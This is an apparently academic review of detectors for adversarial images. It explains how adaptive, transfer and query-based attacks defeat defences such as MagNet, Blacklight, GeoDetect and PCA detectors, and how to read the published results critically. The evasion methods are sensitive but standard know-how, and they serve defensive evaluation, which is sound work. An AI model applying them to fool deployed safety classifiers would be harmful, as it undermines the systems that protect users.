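A loss function is inconsistent if a failed attack can achieve its best value. A weighted sum of the classifier and detector scores is inconsistent in this way. Suppose the classifier score is negative when the attack fools the classifier, and the detector score is negative when it evades the detector. Image A scores −5 on the classifier and +1 on the detector, while image B scores −0.5 on both. Only B succeeds, but with equal weights A's sum is −4 and B's is −1. A perfect optimiser would therefore return A, and the attack would fail.

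Replacing every negative score with zero fixes the example. A's total is then 1 and B's is 0, and any image with a total of 0 meets both conditions or lies exactly on a threshold. Carlini and Wagner's penalty for low density also stops falling once the image looks typical enough.

A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. The merged function for the dropout detector had the right solutions, but its gradients were poor. The weighted sum may have good gradients and still lead to the wrong image, so a tester has to check for both problems.

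#### Copying the features of a natural image

Tramèr and colleagues also found that "feature adversaries" work well against many detectors. To make the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the attacker picks a natural 8, called x*, and solves

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x*)‖, within the perturbation budget

where φ(x) is the list of values that image x produces in one of the classifier's inner layers. If the attack matches these values closely, the later layers will treat the altered 3 much as they treat the natural 8. A detector that examines only those layers will probably accept it too, provided that it accepts the 8. The attacker meets both conditions with a single target and needs neither λ nor a gradient through the detector.

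The choice of x* matters because some 8s are easier to imitate than others, and the detector may reject a few of them. The method is also of little use against a detector that works on the pixels, since the altered image still looks like a 3.

#### Choosing a different way to search

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the values (0.90, 0.80, 0.79, 0.10) become (0.90, 0.80, 0, 0). If the third value rises by 0.02, the result is (0.90, 0, 0.81, 0). A tiny change to the image can therefore cause an abrupt change in the network's output that the gradient does not reflect.

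Gradient descent may work poorly on such a function, even when the attacker knows every parameter. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with black-box methods, which estimate a direction from the network's scores or use only its final decisions. The attacker still has perfect knowledge, but these methods don't use all of it.

#### Whether a program could do this

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They also criticise designers who take an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence and reuse it without adapting it to the new one.

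This is good evidence against relying on one fixed attack. It doesn't rule out success by a program that chooses among many attacks, or one that reads a defence's code and writes a new objective for it. Part of the work has since become easier to automate. Bryniarski and colleagues suggest adding their updates to tools such as AutoAttack, although they warn against applying them without understanding the defence. *Learning to Verify* starts from adversarial images made with AutoAttack and refines them with an attack that includes the detector.

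### Detectors tested in 2026

Recent papers on detectors often include an adaptive attack. The main adaptive tests in the three examples here did not use MNIST, but the same problems of interpretation would arise if they had.

#### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

*Learning to Verify* keeps the original classifier and adds a second one, the verifier. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images made with PGD to fool both networks. "Activation signatures", which record the neuron activity typical of each class, help make these images resemble natural members of the wrong class.

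On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful PGD examples got past the verifier, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of natural images. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, let through 98% to 100%. The verifier did better because it was trained against the attack. In one comparison, leaving out that training raised the share of examples that got past it from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on natural images but made detection slightly worse. Only 51% of PGD examples got past a version trained without them.

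The verifier let through 96% of inputs from an L2 attack modelled on Carlini–Wagner. The paper presents this as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation, but the size of the allowed change probably matters too. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so the largest L2 change PGD could make was √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, while the L2 attack was allowed 3.0.

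Results on a third dataset, STL-10, support this explanation. Its images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the PGD budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2. On this dataset, the L2 attack was more restricted than PGD, and 38% of its examples got past the verifier, compared with 51% for PGD.

The paper checks that every adversarial image it counts received the target label and stayed within the budget. It also tries three L-infinity attacks, which got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 at rates between 57.1% and 57.5%. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because all three attacks use similar gradient steps and could fail for the same reason. The paper does not test selective or orthogonal updates, so the 57% is a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve within that budget.

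#### Distances between image representations

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) protects models that match images with text. Its detector compares an image's internal representation with those of a batch of natural images. One version uses the average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours, and another uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point.

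The adaptive attack subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack's main objective. The attacker uses one batch of natural images to calculate that score, and the detector uses another. The table gives some of the AUCs on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs:

| Model and what the attack alters | Nearest neighbours, ordinary attack | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive |
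|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet), image representation | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP (ViT), image representation | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF, image representation | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| ALBEF, combined image and text representation | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0.743 | 0.898 |

An AUC of 0.514 is hardly better than guessing, and 0.316 means that the detector usually rated adversarial images as more natural than natural ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless say that their detector remains robust, particularly with LID, and some of the LID results on another dataset do stay above 0.9.

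In the last row, the attack tried to reduce the LID score, but the AUC rose from 0.743 to 0.898, so the images became easier to detect instead of harder. The fixed weight of 0.1 may have been wrong for this case, or the score on one batch may have been a poor guide to the score on another. An attacker could average the score over many batches, as in the successful attack on dropout. The comparison is imperfect because the adaptive tests on ALBEF used smaller batches and fewer neighbours than the ordinary ones.

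Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also report that the detector is robust to selective updates. They use "robust" for the results above too, so a reader needs the AUCs to judge that claim.

#### Testing batches of images

*USAD* decides whether a batch of images contains adversarial ones. It measures how widely the classifier's features are spread across the batch and how much each image's features vary when the detector adds random noise, then combines the two statistics. The test wrongly flags a batch of natural images about 5% of the time.

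With batches of 10 adversarial CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the combined test flagged every batch under ordinary PGD and 81.8% under an adaptive version. With batches of 20, it flagged 99.8% under the adaptive attack. Larger batches help because the same small difference is less likely to arise by chance in 20 images than in 10.

Each statistic alone did much worse than the combined test. With batches of 10, the detection rate of the feature-spread statistic fell from 100% to 18.6% under an attack aimed at it. The noise statistic detected 48.6% of batches under ordinary PGD and 38.8% under an attack aimed at it. The combined test may be stronger because evading both statistics is difficult. It may also be harder to optimise against, since its formula combines the two statistics using their estimated correlation.

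One check would be to run the attack aimed only at the spread and submit its images to the combined test. If that attack did better than the one aimed at the combined test, the 81.8% would partly reflect a poor search. The attacker can also hide adversarial images among natural ones. In batches of 50 with 80% natural images, the combined test flagged only 35% of batches under ordinary PGD, which does not try to evade the test.

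### Signs of a broken evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of poor gradients. They wrote the list for classifiers, and most of the items need a small adjustment for detectors.

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** With the same objective and budget, many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. If they do worse, the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
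- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** One of the nine ICLR defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With adversarial training it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' white-box attack, but images made on another model reduced this to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and reduced it to 30%.
- **An attack with no budget still fails.** Without a limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a natural 8. If the detector rejects 5% of natural digits, an unlimited attack should therefore be able to succeed at least 95% of the time, and in fact every time if the attacker picks an 8 that the detector accepts.
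- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. For a detector, the tester should count only points that also pass detection.
- **A larger budget does not help.** Every image allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so the best attack cannot get worse. When a detector catches more images as the budget grows, as in some of the PGD tests on MNIST, the attack is probably making larger changes than it needs.

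Two further signs are specific to detectors. The first is that an attack that includes the detector produces images that are easier to detect than those from an attack that ignores it. This should not happen, but it did with LID on ALBEF. The second is that the success rate changes a lot after a small change to λ or to the form of the loss, which means that the result depends on the tester's choices.

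These signs can reveal a bad attack, but their absence doesn't prove that an attack is good. When one appears, examining the images on which the attack failed often reveals the cause. If the classifier gives the target label but the detector's score has hardly moved, the gradient through the detector may be masked. If the detector's score is far below its threshold but the label is still correct, the attack has used too much of its perturbation on lowering that score. If the classifier's and detector's scores alternately rise and fall, their gradients probably conflict, and the orthogonal update is worth trying.

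## Limited knowledge: substitute models, transfer and queries

An attacker who lacks the detector's parameters cannot calculate its gradient. Instead, the attacker can train a similar system, attack that one, and submit the resulting images to the real system, or send the real system many images and learn from its outputs. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the type of detector and how the designer trained it, uses the first method.

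### Transfer from a substitute model

Carlini and Wagner simulated this attacker on MNIST by splitting the training data:

1. Train two copies of the system, each on a different half of the training set.
2. Give the attacker every parameter of one copy and treat the other as the real system.
3. Run the L2 attack on the attacker's copy, starting from each test image.
4. Submit the results to the other copy and count how many fool it.

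They first did this with two ordinary classifiers, to find out how much distortion a transferred attack needs when there is no detector. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.1. When both copies used the extra "adversarial" class of Grosse and colleagues, the success rate was again 98%, and the distortion was 5.3, or 4% higher.

Not having the parameters therefore increased the distortion the attacker needed far more than the detector did. The same attack needed a distortion of only 2.05 when the attacker had full access to an unprotected network. A distortion of 5.1 is well above 3.81, the level at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice the changes. The changes in these images are therefore probably noticeable, though not because of the detector.

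Limiting the attacker's knowledge protected the kernel density detector even less. The defender calculated the density score from 95% of the training data and the attacker used the other 5%, yet the attack succeeded with the same distortion as before. This is to be expected, because the score for an image labelled "8" averages its similarity to the training 8s, and about 300 of them give nearly the same average as 5,700. The attacker also had the classifier, and so could calculate the features that the score compares.

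| System | Distortion with full access | Distortion with limited knowledge | Success with limited knowledge | What the limited attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.05 | 5.1 | 98% | The classifier |
| Extra class | 2.26 | 5.3 | 98% | The combined classifier and detector |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | 3.81 | Rate not given | The defender's 95% of the data |
| Dropout | 3.68 | 3.68 | 90% | The network |
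| Dropout, stronger attack | 3.68 | 4.23 | 98% | The network |

An attacker could fool the dropout detector 98% of the time at a distortion of 4.23 but, surprisingly, needed 5.1 to fool an undefended network equally often. This is probably because the dropout attack works on many sampled versions of the network at once, which favours changes that fool all of them, while the attack on the undefended network used a single substitute. If so, 5.1 overstates the distortion needed for transfer, and an attacker with several substitutes could probably do better against the extra class too.

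Carlini and Wagner explain the small gap between the two dropout attacks similarly, since even an attacker with full access has to fool unseen networks. They regard this as a success for the defence, because it makes the attack with full access nearly as hard as the attack without it.

One set of Carlini and Wagner's transfer results should not count as evidence about MNIST. They report that, for Metzen and colleagues' detector, low-confidence examples transferred between two detectors 84% of the time "on MNIST", and that high-confidence examples raised this to 98% with 28% more distortion. But the detector's designers claimed robustness only on CIFAR-10, and the other distortions Carlini and Wagner give for it are for CIFAR-10. They also say the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals, which fits CIFAR-10 better. "MNIST" may be a slip, although they could have trained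 a version for the digits without describing it.

A test that splits one dataset between attacker and defender favours the attacker, whose data are as plentiful and as clean as the defender's. The substitute also has the same architecture. Aldahdooh and colleagues changed the architecture slightly, giving their substitute for the MNIST classifier one extra dropout layer. The substitute labelled 99.3% of the test digits correctly. They ran ordinary attacks on it, without trying to evade any detector, and found that the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality still performed well on MNIST. This attacker lacks the classifier's parameters and is unaware of the detector, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows its type and trains a copy of it.

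### MagNet and its random choice of networks

If transfer depends on the attacker building a good copy, a designer might try to make the system hard to copy. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) argued that no defence could realistically withstand an attacker who knows everything, and they designed theirs for an attacker with limited knowledge.

MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reproduce it. Meng and Chen trained them only on natural images, so an autoencoder should reproduce a natural digit well and an unusual image badly. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the defence as two stages in series:

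1. A detector compares the image x with its reproduction AE(x) and rejects it if the two differ too much.
2. If the image passes, the "reformer", also an autoencoder, reproduces it, and the classifier labels the reproduction instead of the original.

The detector is meant to catch large changes, and the reformer to remove small ones. One version of the detector measures the difference in pixels, ‖x − AE(x)‖. Another compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to the two images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

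JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where m = (p + q)/2

If the classifier gives an altered 3 a 90% probability of being an 8 and 10% of being a 3, but gives the reproduction of that image 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.28. The divergence ranges from 0, for identical probabilities, to ln 2, or about 0.69.

In a zero-knowledge test on MNIST, Meng and Chen reported accuracy above 99% against nine of ten attacks. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the reformer itself, every image fooled it.

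Meng and Chen trained several autoencoders and chose among them at random for each input. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the training objective penalises similarity between the autoencoders, because a random choice between near-copies would give no protection. Meng and Chen report that this method raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0 to 80%. They compare the hidden choice to a cipher key, since the attacker would have to fool every candidate.

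Transfer weakens the comparison, as it does for any secret parameters, because an image that fools one autoencoder may well fool another trained to reproduce the same digits. The attacker can also train several autoencoders of their own and minimise the sum of the losses, as in the successful attack on dropout. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested transfer against MagNet on MNIST by making adversarial images on copies and trying them on a separately trained system. Aldahdooh and colleagues list MagNet among the detectors that attackers can circumvent.

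MagNet also had trouble with attacks that did not take it into account. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it was less effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the EAD attack, which favours changes with a small L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels). Aldahdooh and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested the detectors without the reformer. At a false-positive rate of 0.2% on MNIST, the detectors caught every FGSM image but only 5% of successful PGD images with an L1 budget of 10. They caught 11% of PGD images with an L2 budget of 1 and 93% with a budget of 2. The full system might still have corrected many of the images that its detectors missed, since the reformer is designed to correct small changes.

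### Training a substitute with queries

The split-data test assumes that the attacker has thousands of labelled digits. Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can manage with far fewer by using the real system to label them:

1. Collect a few images of each digit, if necessary by writing them.
2. Send them to the real system and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute on these labels.
4. Alter each image by a small step in the direction that changes the substitute's output most, and add the results to the collection.
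5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then attack the substitute and submit the results.

The altered images show where the real system's decision boundaries lie, which the original digits mostly do not. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds, which requires 6,400 queries.

In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues used this method to test nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They avoided the MNIST digits because they expected nearly every defence to do well on them. The attacker had between 1% and 100% of the training images, discarded the original labels and queried the defence for new ones.

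Each defence was scored by how many percentage points it added to the accuracy of an undefended classifier under the same attack. When the attacker had all the training images, seven of the nine defences added less than 25 points on CIFAR-10. The other two both reject suspicious inputs. One of them, Buffer Zones, passes the image through several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the input, and rejects it unless they all agree. With eight classifiers it added 66.7 points against a momentum attack, but lost 17 points of accuracy on unattacked images.

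The other exception was "The Odds are Odd", the statistical test that Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated with full knowledge. It added 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 against the same attack. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of data, its gain was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so any protection it gives depends heavily on the images.

The gain in accuracy is hard to compare across attackers. If a weak attacker's images fool the undefended classifier only 15% of the time, no defence can add more than 15 points. A version of Buffer Zones with two classifiers added only 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had 1% of the data, but the small gain does not mean that having less data made the attacker more dangerous.

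### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also work without a substitute model and use the system's answers to queries to improve one image directly. The method depends on whether the system returns scores or only the final label.

#### Using the scores

Zeroth order optimization (ZOO) estimates the gradient by trial. For each pixel, the attacker sends one copy of the image with that pixel slightly brighter and another with it slightly darker:

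∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score, h is the size of the change and eᵢ is the unit vector for pixel i. Suppose h is 0.01 and the probability of "3" is 0.940 for the brighter copy and 0.946 for the darker one. The estimated derivative is −0.006/0.02 = −0.3, so brightening the pixel should help an attack on a 3. The attacker then takes a step and estimates again. Estimating the full gradient for an MNIST image takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries, so a hundred steps would take more than 150,000, unless the attacker updates only some of the pixels each time.

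The designer can disrupt this method without improving the classifier. If the system rounds its probabilities to one decimal place, both copies score 0.9, so the estimated derivative is zero. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that adding noise to the scores also works.

The Square attack, one of the four in AutoAttack, searches at random instead:

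1. Choose a random square in the image and shift its pixels to the edge of the perturbation budget.
2. Query the system for its scores.
3. Keep the change if it narrows the lead of the correct digit over its nearest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each attempt in the Square attack uses one query, and a run typically takes up to a few thousand. In tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, Square could change each pixel by at most 80 of 255 levels, and it cut the accuracy of an unprotected MNIST classifier from 98.7% to 4.7%.

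#### Using only the label

A decision-based attack needs nothing but the final label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the system already labels wrongly and works backwards. To disguise a 3 as an 8, the attacker can start from a natural 8:

1. Move the current image a little in a random direction, then a little towards the original 3.
2. Query the system.
3. Keep the new image if it still has the wrong label, and otherwise discard it.
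4. Repeat until the image is close enough to the 3.

HopSkipJump chooses its direction more carefully. It first finds a point on the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the original and the mislabelled image. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attack then sends many slightly altered copies of the boundary image and averages the alterations, reversing the sign of those that restore the correct label. In a two-pixel example, suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep the wrong label while (−1, 0) and (0, −1) restore the correct one. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which points from the boundary into the mislabelled region. The attack takes a step in that direction, then repeats the halving search between the new image and the original.

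*Enhancing Stateful Detection* puts the number of queries needed for a successful attack on an undefended classifier at 20,000 to 24,000 for HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000 for the Boundary attack. These figures come from work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and are far above the 1,000 that Vassilev and colleagues give as typical of recent attacks. Such counts mean little unless the distortion of the final image is also given. Both attacks start with an adversarial image and use queries to bring it closer to the original, so the count depends on how much distortion the attacker accepts. For the same reason, it is not very informative that HopSkipJump reduced the accuracy of Aldahdooh and colleagues' MNIST classifier to zero.

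These attacks leave different traces from gradient attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that, on MNIST, the combined density and dropout detector did well against HopSkipJump, while the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality caught only around 60% of the attack's images. A third detector, trained on PGD images, worked on MNIST against Square but not against the other three black-box attacks they tried. None of the attacks used information from the detectors.

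### When the attacker can see rejections

To adapt a decision-based attack to a detector, the attacker only has to change the success criterion, so that a query succeeds if the system accepts the image and mislabels it. When attacking an image of a 3, the Boundary attack can start from a natural 8, which usually meets both conditions, and move towards the 3, discarding every image that the system rejects. The attack needs neither a gradient nor a loss function for the detector, so it is a useful check on detectors that may be masking their gradients.

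The detector may still make the search harder. The set of accepted, mislabelled images is smaller and may have a more complicated edge, and the attack can get stuck before it reaches the 3. A random detector may also accept an image close to the threshold once and reject it the next time. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this takes several times as many queries. Mahmood and colleagues left these attacks out of their study because earlier work suggested that even a little random noise could stop them.

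The success of a score-based attack depends heavily on what the system returns when it rejects an image. If it returns no scores, ZOO cannot complete its estimate for the pixel it is testing, but Square can treat the rejection as a failed attempt and try another square. A system that returned the detector's own score would be far easier to attack, since the attacker could use that score to search for an image that passes.

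Mahmood and colleagues point out that a rejected image comes back without a digit label, so the attacker cannot use it to train a substitute that has only digit classes. They think this partly explains why the two detectors did best. They argue against giving the substitute an extra class for rejected images. The attacker could instead train a second substitute on the accept-or-reject answers alone and attack the pair through a merged function. The attacker may also lose little data, because if the queries are natural images, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% still returns labels for 95% of them.

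### Detectors that watch the sequence of queries

Query attacks send thousands of nearly identical images, which a defender can look for by keeping a record of past inputs. This is called stateful detection. An early version by Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared each new image with earlier ones from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by opening more accounts.

Blacklight, published in 2022, compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection*, it first rounds the pixels to coarse levels, so a small change to a pixel usually leaves it at the same level. It then cuts the image into short windows and computes a hash, or fingerprint, for each one. Identical windows always have the same hash, and the system flags a new image if it shares too many hashes with an earlier one.

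Ordinary users can also send similar images. A security camera, for example, produces one nearly identical frame after another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection*, the work of Lee, Fang and Chang, therefore adds a second test. Once the system has collected at least 15 similar queries, it takes the probability that the classifier gives each of them for the label of the first one. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so these probabilities should drift, while those for camera frames should vary independently. The Ljung–Box test measures this:

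Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities that are k queries apart. With 15 queries and only k = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives a Q of 6.6, which would arise by chance about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.6, which would arise about 20% of the time. The system flags a sequence if the chance is below 2.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on MNIST. They hid 50 queries from an attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks, including Square, the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump:

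| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, attack queries flagged | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives were camera frames, which made up 29% of the harmless images. Blacklight would raise far fewer false alarms in a system that receives few such frames, so the new method's advantage depends on who uses the system. Even a 6% false positive rate is high here, because if it applies to all 7,000 harmless images, the detector flags about 420 of them to catch 50 attack queries.

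The detector identified the attacks after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before an ordinary HopSkipJump attack would have finished. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the queries less similar.

#### OARS and the reply to it

Oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the detector's rejections to evade it. It first sends similar images with different amounts of random noise to find how much is needed to avoid a flag. It then runs an existing attack, such as HopSkipJump, with that much noise in its queries.

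Lee and colleagues tested OARS on 20 images from each dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries. The noise values below are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They give the largest shift in either direction for HopSkipJump and the standard deviation for the Boundary attack. The new detector's figures are for its similarity test alone, with randomised rounding.

| Attack and dataset | Noise against Blacklight | Success | Noise against the new detector | Success |
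|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 6.5 | 0% | 13.7 | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 8.1 | 35% | 17.9 | 0% |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 0% | 8.1 | 0% |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 4.7 | 55% | 8.8 | 0% |

Lee and colleagues say that the OARS attack evades their detector only with a self-defeating amount of noise. In these results, however, OARS never succeeded against the detector, and the noise is not obviously excessive. A shift of 13.7 levels is about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is large for a colour photograph but less than a fifth of the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST.

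The zeros are hard to interpret as well. OARS also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had concluded that stateful defences were not yet secure against black-box attacks, so this version of the attack may have been weak. The two detectors' results differ only on ImageNet, where OARS succeeded against Blacklight on 7 and 11 images out of 20.

Lee and colleagues also found a more efficient way to evade Blacklight than spreading random noise over the whole image. They changed one randomly chosen pixel in each window by a full rounding level, which alters that window's hash without changing the other pixels. Combined with the Boundary attack, this produced adversarial examples with a small distortion. Their own detector uses random numbers to hide its rounding rule and prevent the same trick, but the success against Blacklight is a further reason to doubt their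 claim that any evasion of the new detector would need heavy noise.

The second phase gives the attacker another way to avoid detection, because it can only clear sequences that the similarity test has already flagged. HopSkipJump sends its altered copies in batches, and the order within a batch does not matter, so an attacker could shuffle the copies or mix in unrelated images to weaken the correlation. The tests with OARS did not cover this phase.

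Stateful detection, which looks for sequences of similar queries, does not protect against an attacker who has a good substitute model. The attacker can make and check the adversarial image on the substitute, then submit it to the system only once. Such a substitute is easy to build for MNIST because anyone can download the training digits.

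## What results on MNIST show and do not show

A detector that separates natural digits from adversarial ones may rely on a property common to adversarial examples or on one specific to MNIST. Every MNIST digit sits near the middle of the frame on a background of exact zeros, and most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Colour photographs rarely have any of these properties. At least one early detector depended on the empty background.

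### The border-pixel artefact

Applied to the pixels of MNIST, principal component analysis (PCA) gives 784 components, each a weighted sum of pixels. The last ones hardly vary across the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, noticed that adversarial images have unusually large values in the last components. They built a detector on this:

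1. Subtract the average training image and calculate the components.
2. Divide each component by its standard deviation over the training images, so that all of them vary equally on natural images.
3. Calculate the variance of the values from the 700th component onwards, and reject the image if it is too large.

On MNIST, the detector had an AUC of 1.00 against both FGSM and an iterative attack. Every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty that becomes infinite when the score moves more than one standard deviation from that average. With this penalty, their search produced no adversarial digits.

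Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and traced it to the border of the image, where natural digits are almost always black. A pixel that is black in every training image produces a component with no variance apart from rounding errors. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so the detector's second step divides by numbers close to zero. A change of 0.01 along a component with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁵ becomes 10¹³, so the detector in effect checks whether the border is perfectly black.

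Ordinary attacks fail this check because the gradient at a border pixel is rarely exactly zero. FGSM brightens the pixel by the full budget whenever the gradient is positive. But an attacker can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that changed only the early components, and the detector could not catch them because the late components still had the values of the natural digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel's search probably failed because any step that brightened a border pixel sent the score far outside the permitted range.

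An honest user could also fail the check, because a scanner that leaves a trace of grey in one corner would produce the same enormous score. The MNIST test set cannot reveal this problem, since its images were cleaned and centred in the same way as the training images.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of natural and adversarial images, and concluded that the detector was specific to MNIST. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUCs on CIFAR-10 of 1.00 against FGSM and 0.93 against the iterative attack. The size of the changes to the images may explain much of this disagreement. An FGSM step of 10/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to 2.17, about 13 times the mean distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner also compared the average size of each component, without the division that makes the original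 score so sensitive. The late components may therefore reveal large changes to a photograph but not small ones.

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) reuses the idea behind the original detector. It alters each CIFAR-10 image along its least significant components and raises an alarm if the label changes. A natural image should keep its label, because those components carry little information about its content. The paper reports good results against an attack that had broken simpler PCA defences. To evade this version, an attacker would look for images that keep their wrong label when altered, as a high-confidence adversarial example might.

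### Classifying with fewer components

If adversarial changes depended on the late components, a classifier that ignored them should be much harder to attack. For example, a linear classifier's score might be a + 10b, where a varies widely between natural digits and b hardly varies. A digit with a score of 3 lies 3/√101, or about 0.3, from the decision boundary, because the attacker can use the large weight on b. Removing b raises the distance to 3 and has little effect on how natural digits are classified.

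Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, turned this into a defence. They project the training images onto the first K components, train a new classifier on the projected images and project every later input in the same way. The system has no detector and gives every image a label. They reported that even an attacker who knew everything about the system had to modify inputs up to five times as much, while accuracy on natural inputs usually fell by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points. They acknowledged that the defence did not make attacks negligible in every case.

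Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the PCA defence with 26 values of K, the number of components kept, ranging from 9 to 784. Each classifier was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, because PCA discards the spatial arrangement of pixels, which a convolutional network needs. The best version kept 25 components and was nearly three times as hard to attack as the one that kept all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and even harder to attack.

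The comparison changes both the number of components and the type of network. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a second test. They projected each digit onto the early components, converted the result back into an image and trained a convolutional network on these images. With at least 25 components, the network labelled 99% of digits correctly, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images. The late components had reduced robustness only in the weaker network.

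### Pixels that are nearly black or white

Turning every pixel fully black or fully white, one of the simplifications used in feature squeezing, works surprisingly well on MNIST. With a threshold of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, but thresholding still turns it black. Only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and in a typical digit these are mostly on the edges of the strokes. In a photograph, pixel values spread across the whole range, so many lie near any threshold, and thresholding also destroys much of the picture.

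Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network had reduced during training to a few filters that each pass on only pixels above a certain brightness. The network's resistance at a budget of 0.3 therefore comes partly from a property of the digits. The same training gives much weaker results on photographs. In tests by Pu and colleagues, networks trained this way kept 94.2% accuracy under PGD on MNIST but 47.3% on CIFAR-10.

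Thresholding offers less protection in other norms. Flipping a black pixel takes a change of just over 0.5, and an L2 or L0 attacker can concentrate changes on the few pixels that matter most. The L2 attack by He and colleagues still fooled a thresholding classifier.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, made a similar criticism of the network by Mądry and colleagues. They found it highly vulnerable to L2 changes and not much better than simple thresholding against L-infinity ones. Their own classifier uses analysis by synthesis, which means that it tries to redraw the image it has to label:

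1. Train a separate generative model on each digit, so that one model can draw only 0s, another only 1s, and so on.
2. For a new image, search each model for the drawing that explains the image best.
3. Choose the digit whose model gives the best explanation.

An altered 3 still looks more like a drawing of a 3 than of an 8, so a small change should not alter the result. The method can also reject images that none of the ten models fits well. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried a related idea in 2016, using a decoder that reconstructs a digit partly from the classifier's logits. Reconstructions of adversarial images usually differed more from their inputs than reconstructions of clean images did. Using this difference to detect adversarial images gave an AUC of 0.96 on MNIST against an attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

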